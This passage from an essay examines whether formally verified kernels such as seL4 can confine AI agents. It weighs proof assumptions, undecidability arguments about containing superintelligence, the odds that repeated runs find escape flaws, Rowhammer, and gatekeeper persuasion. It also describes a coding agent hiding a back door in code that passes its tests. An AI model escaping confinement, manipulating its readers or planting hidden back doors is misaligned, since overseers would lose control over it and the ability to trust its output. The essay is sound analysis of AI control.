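Trying to prove this also exposed leaks that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that deleted its own capability could find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring the system's set-up to store, in a place no partition can reach, a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary. They also had to rule out some kinds of message between partitions and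 make device drivers check for input instead of receiving interrupts.

These restrictions limit how far the theorem applies to agents. The communication channels between partitions must stay fixed, but an agent may need a new channel partway through a task. The designer can set up a new arrangement of channels for each task, as the router manager does, but the proof doesn't cover the switch between arrangements.

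### The assumptions and what has happened to them

Murray and colleagues write that attackers have broken systems with published security proofs because the proof was wrong, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the proven property was weaker than people thought. They consider an incorrect proof a minor worry for seL4 because a small program checks every step. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* likewise advises readers to worry about the assumptions, which are much more likely to cause trouble.

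Developers have removed or weakened some of these assumptions since 2013. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describe the checks on compiled code and system set-up:

| Assumption | 2013 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | Assumed | Proved on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V |
| The kernel's assembly code is correct | Assumed, 450 lines | Assumed, about 340 lines on Arm |
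| The start-up code leaves the kernel in a sound state | Assumed | Assumed, about 1,200 lines |
| The system's first state fits the policy | Assumed | Verified set-up on some platforms |
| The hardware works as its formal model predicts | Assumed | Assumed |
| No device overwrites the kernel's memory | Direct access disabled | Such devices absent or their drivers verified |
| The kernel uses one processor core | Assumed | Assumed, with multicore proofs in progress |
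| Programs can't signal through timing | Not covered | Not covered, with proofs in progress |

The proofs also cover more versions of the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, engineers completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026. They also proved functional correctness on RISC-V for a version that can limit each program's processor time.

Several flaws have turned up outside seL4's proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reports a bug, present since version 4.0.0, in an unverified configuration for x86 processors. A program holding two common kinds of capability could use it to crash the kernel. The foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes work on checking assumptions and improving unverified code, and notes that engineers found some of the fixed bugs while extending the proofs. Version 17.0.0 followed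 an audit of code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported several of the problems, though the announcement doesn't specify whether an AI model found them.

These cases support the theorem and also show its limits. When the Foundation says where a flaw is, it is usually in code or configurations that lack a complete proof. But an operator who hears only that seL4 is "verified" might well install the x86 version with the bug.

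The proof's hardware assumptions may be its weakest. In *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, Meier and Liu (2024) argue that these assumptions "don't match reality", because a modern chip contains many processors running their own untrustworthy firmware. The proof treats the main processor as the only thing that can freely write to memory. If another processor on the chip can do so too, it may be able to overwrite even a correct kernel.

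Sison points out that nobody has proved that seL4's formal specification does everything developers would expect from reading the manual. For example, the manual describes a call that waits for a signal from another program. The kernel matches its specification, but the existing proofs don't establish that this call behaves as the manual describes. Proofs for some calls like this are nearly finished.

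### Does undecidability rule out containment?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, reach a very different conclusion about a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They argue that no algorithm can contain one. Their proof resembles the one by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman on the spread of rights:

1. A machine counts as containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. The strategy needs a test that determines, for any program and input, whether running the program would cause harm.
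2. Suppose such a test exists. Take any program T and build a new one that first runs T and then, if T finishes, performs a harmful action.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes. Applying the test to it would therefore reveal whether T ever finishes.
4. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the test can't exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program at all, and conclude that nobody can compute whether to stop it.

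The proof that no such test exists is sound, but its definition of containment requires much more than a boundary provides. Under that definition, a control strategy must stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one. The mail assistant's harness does neither, since it blocks a harmless request for message 4,981 and allows a ruinous reply to the supplier. But it never has to predict the consequences of an action, because it only looks up an entry in a table, and that lookup always finishes.

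Step 2 also needs a program that can perform the harmful action. Alfonseca and colleagues explicitly assume that the machine's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. A capability system can leave that operation out. If no program in the system has any means of causing a given harm, the test always returns "no", and its result gives no information about T. The proof also relies on isolation, since it treats running T as harmless because a Turing machine is cut off from the outside world.

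The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge raised a different objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER grants that no procedure can check every program, but points out that engineers routinely prove properties of particular programs. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs and is easier to analyse.

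Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argue that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. Their argument is a fair reply to anyone who wants to verify the AI itself. CSER's suggestion also offers little help with today's large language models, because developers don't write the models' behaviour as readable code.

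But neither argument affects a proof about the system that confines the program. The seL4 kernel can run a complete copy of Linux, which can execute any program that fits in its memory and process whatever arrives from an untrusted network. The engineers verified the kernel without proving anything about Linux. The programs that the kernel confines already have the generality that Alfonseca and colleagues attribute to a superintelligence.

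Alfonseca and colleagues' result does apply to a filter that reads a proposed program and predicts whether it will do harm. If the filter has to handle every possible program, it must sometimes be wrong or fail to answer. They accept that approximate methods could still make the error rate very small. In practice, such filters make many errors unrelated to this theoretical limit, such as errors about what a user agreed to.

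### Repeated searches for a flaw

Intelligence does matter when one of the assumptions is false. The theorem then guarantees nothing, but the program still has to find the flaw and work out how to use it. If each run finds a usable flaw with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k runs finds it is:

```
1 − (1 − q)^k
```

| Chance per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
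|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 99.996% | practically 100% |

If a model has a 0.001 chance of finding a flaw in a single run, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding it at least once in a thousand runs. If a more skilled model raises the chance per run to 0.01, the chance that all thousand runs miss the flaw is about 1 in 23,000. The weaker model needs about 693 runs for an even chance of finding the flaw, and the stronger one needs about 69. An operator who runs ten times as many copies of the same model therefore takes on roughly the same risk as one who switches to a model ten times as likely to succeed in each run.

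Real runs aren't independent. Copies of one model may all overlook the same thing, which lowers the true figure. Agents that can leave each other notes don't have to start over each time, which raises it.

The same formula shows how little a test without escapes can establish. If a thousand test runs produce no escape, the chance of escape per run could still be as high as 0.003 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, another thousand runs would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one escape. The result also applies only to the model tested, and the next model may be better at finding flaws.

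If the boundary has no flaw, q is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of runs. A proof is useful in practice because it rules out whole classes of flaw for every attacker, so long as its assumptions hold, whereas testing can show that q was small only for the attackers who tried. Heiser mentions that DARPA, the US defence research agency, invited attendees at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only the people who tried and the time they had.

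Engineers can't prove everything correct, because Heiser reports that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. He also cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code, and estimates that a mainstream operating system therefore has thousands. By the same rule, the 1,540 or so lines of assembly and start-up code that seL4's proofs don't cover would contain between one and five bugs. The true number may well be lower, because engineers have reviewed this code closely by hand. The start-up code also runs before any confined program does.

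### Programs that can make an assumption false

Some assumptions are true when a program starts, but the program can make them false. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges packed closely together. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. The program reads only memory it has permission to read, yet it can alter memory that belongs to something else.

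Heiser lists this among the cases where a verified kernel can no longer guarantee anything, since the proof assumes that memory keeps its contents. A is no longer independent of p. The theorem remains true, because it applies only when A is true, but an operator can't check A once and then rely on it for every program.

The possibility of undiscovered physical effects in hardware weakens the claim that intelligence makes no difference to confinement. A simple program is unlikely to discover such an effect, but a very capable one might. Designers can reduce the risk by using memory that detects or corrects changed bits, or by running the untrusted program on a separate machine. Each measure relies on its own assumptions, but an attacker may then have to defeat two unrelated protections.

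Nobody can list every physical effect that a program might exploit. Lampson likewise doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel for leaks in even a moderately complex system. A confinement theorem therefore gives more confidence about a program's requests to the kernel than about the physical effects its computations might have on the machine.

### Doing more harm within the bound

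A more intelligent program can also do more harm without breaching its boundary. Besides a right or wrong order, the mail assistant's reply to the supplier could contain a persuasive request for an unusual favour. A model that writes well could produce such a request on its first attempt, whereas a program choosing characters at random would almost never produce one. The harness would send the reply like any other.

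A coding agent that can write only to the project directory is in a similar position. An unskilled agent might produce code that doesn't run, or a back door that any reviewer would notice. A more skilled agent could hide the back door in code that passes its tests and looks reasonable. The sandbox wouldn't stop either agent, because their job is to write code in that directory.

In both cases B is the same for the weak program and the strong one. Intelligence affects which of the permitted effects a program can find and bring about. This makes no difference if everything in B is harmless. But if B contains a disastrous effect that is hard to find, the operator is safe only from programs that can't find it, and the operator can't tell from the theorem when a new model can.

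### The person who reads the answers

Much of the older literature on confining AI, often called AI boxing, concerns the people who interact with the confined system. A system that can only answer questions still has a reader, and the reader can usually do things that the system can't. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this kind of system, called an "oracle", in 2012. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that such a system could manipulate the person questioning it.

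In that experiment, one person played the AI and tried to talk another, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. The experiment shows that conversation alone can sometimes persuade a person who has agreed to refuse. It can't establish how often this would happen with trained staff, or how much more persuasive a machine might be than a human.

In seL4's terms, the reader resembles the router manager. Both have authority that the confined component lacks, and the integrity theorem doesn't constrain either of them. But engineers can verify a small manager program, whereas they can't verify a person, who may be tired, sympathetic or mistaken.

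Even if the system persuades someone who reads its output, an operator can limit what that person can do. The person who talks to the system doesn't need the authority to change its boundary, just as an email assistant doesn't need access to the whole mailbox. If a second person must approve any change to the boundary and sees only a fixed-format request, the system has to influence someone it can't address freely.

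According to Alfonseca and colleagues, Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2012 to restrict an AI's answers to yes or no. This leaves the AI almost no room to talk the reader into something new, but it doesn't protect a decision the reader was already going to base on the answer. A single wrong "yes" can do great damage if the question was whether to start a treatment or open a valve.

Yampolskiy also concluded that people should never let such an AI out of its box. In a 2016 paper on containing advanced AI, James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy discussed the conflict between security and usefulness. A complete ban on outside contact would keep the AI from persuading anyone, because nobody would read its output, but it would also leave no reason to run the AI.

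Bostrom's list of control methods, which Alfonseca and colleagues reproduce, includes the more direct response of making the AI less capable by giving it inferior hardware or data. This lowers both the chance that it finds a flaw and the harm it can do with permitted actions, but the operator loses some of the benefit of a more intelligent system.

### Answers that a machine can check

Some answers can be checked without trusting their source. seL4's proofs, for example, took years of skilled work to find, but a small program can check them step by step. If an untrusted AI had written the same proofs, the program would check them in the same way, and the AI's explanations, however persuasive, could not affect the result.

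People still have to read the statement that the AI has proved. A flawless proof that a program "never sends mail to strangers" is of little use if the formal definition of "stranger" excludes anyone who has written to the user before. The checker would miss this mistake because it checks the proof against that definition. But people can have far fewer lines to read carefully, since a short statement may have a very long proof.

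In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed applying this approach to advanced AI in general. They argued that developers should build powerful systems that provably meet human-written requirements, and expected AI to help find the proofs. The approach is attractive because even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. If the requirements could exclude every serious harm, the bound would no longer allow dangerous actions.

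Andrew Dickson criticised such hopes in 2024. He argued that proofs concern symbols and models, and that nobody has models of the physical world detailed and accurate enough to prove that an AI won't cause harm there. Proving that a gene sequence is harmless, for instance, would require predicting what the resulting organism does in a human body.

seL4's record supports part of each position. Engineers have proved strong properties of real code, and those properties hold against programs of any intelligence if the assumptions are true. But they chose properties of memory, registers and messages, and they had the advantage that manufacturers design digital hardware to follow a specification. Even there, the model leaves out timing and may misdescribe the other processors on the chip. The seL4 Foundation itself accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that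 people have to check these by other means.

Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against a proof that an AI is harmless than against a proof that it can't write to a certain file. For the mail assistant, a developer could prove that the harness never sends an order for more than 40 boxes, because the quantity is a number in a message that ordinary code can check. Proving that the reply serves the user's interests would require a formal account of what the user wants and how the supplier will react.
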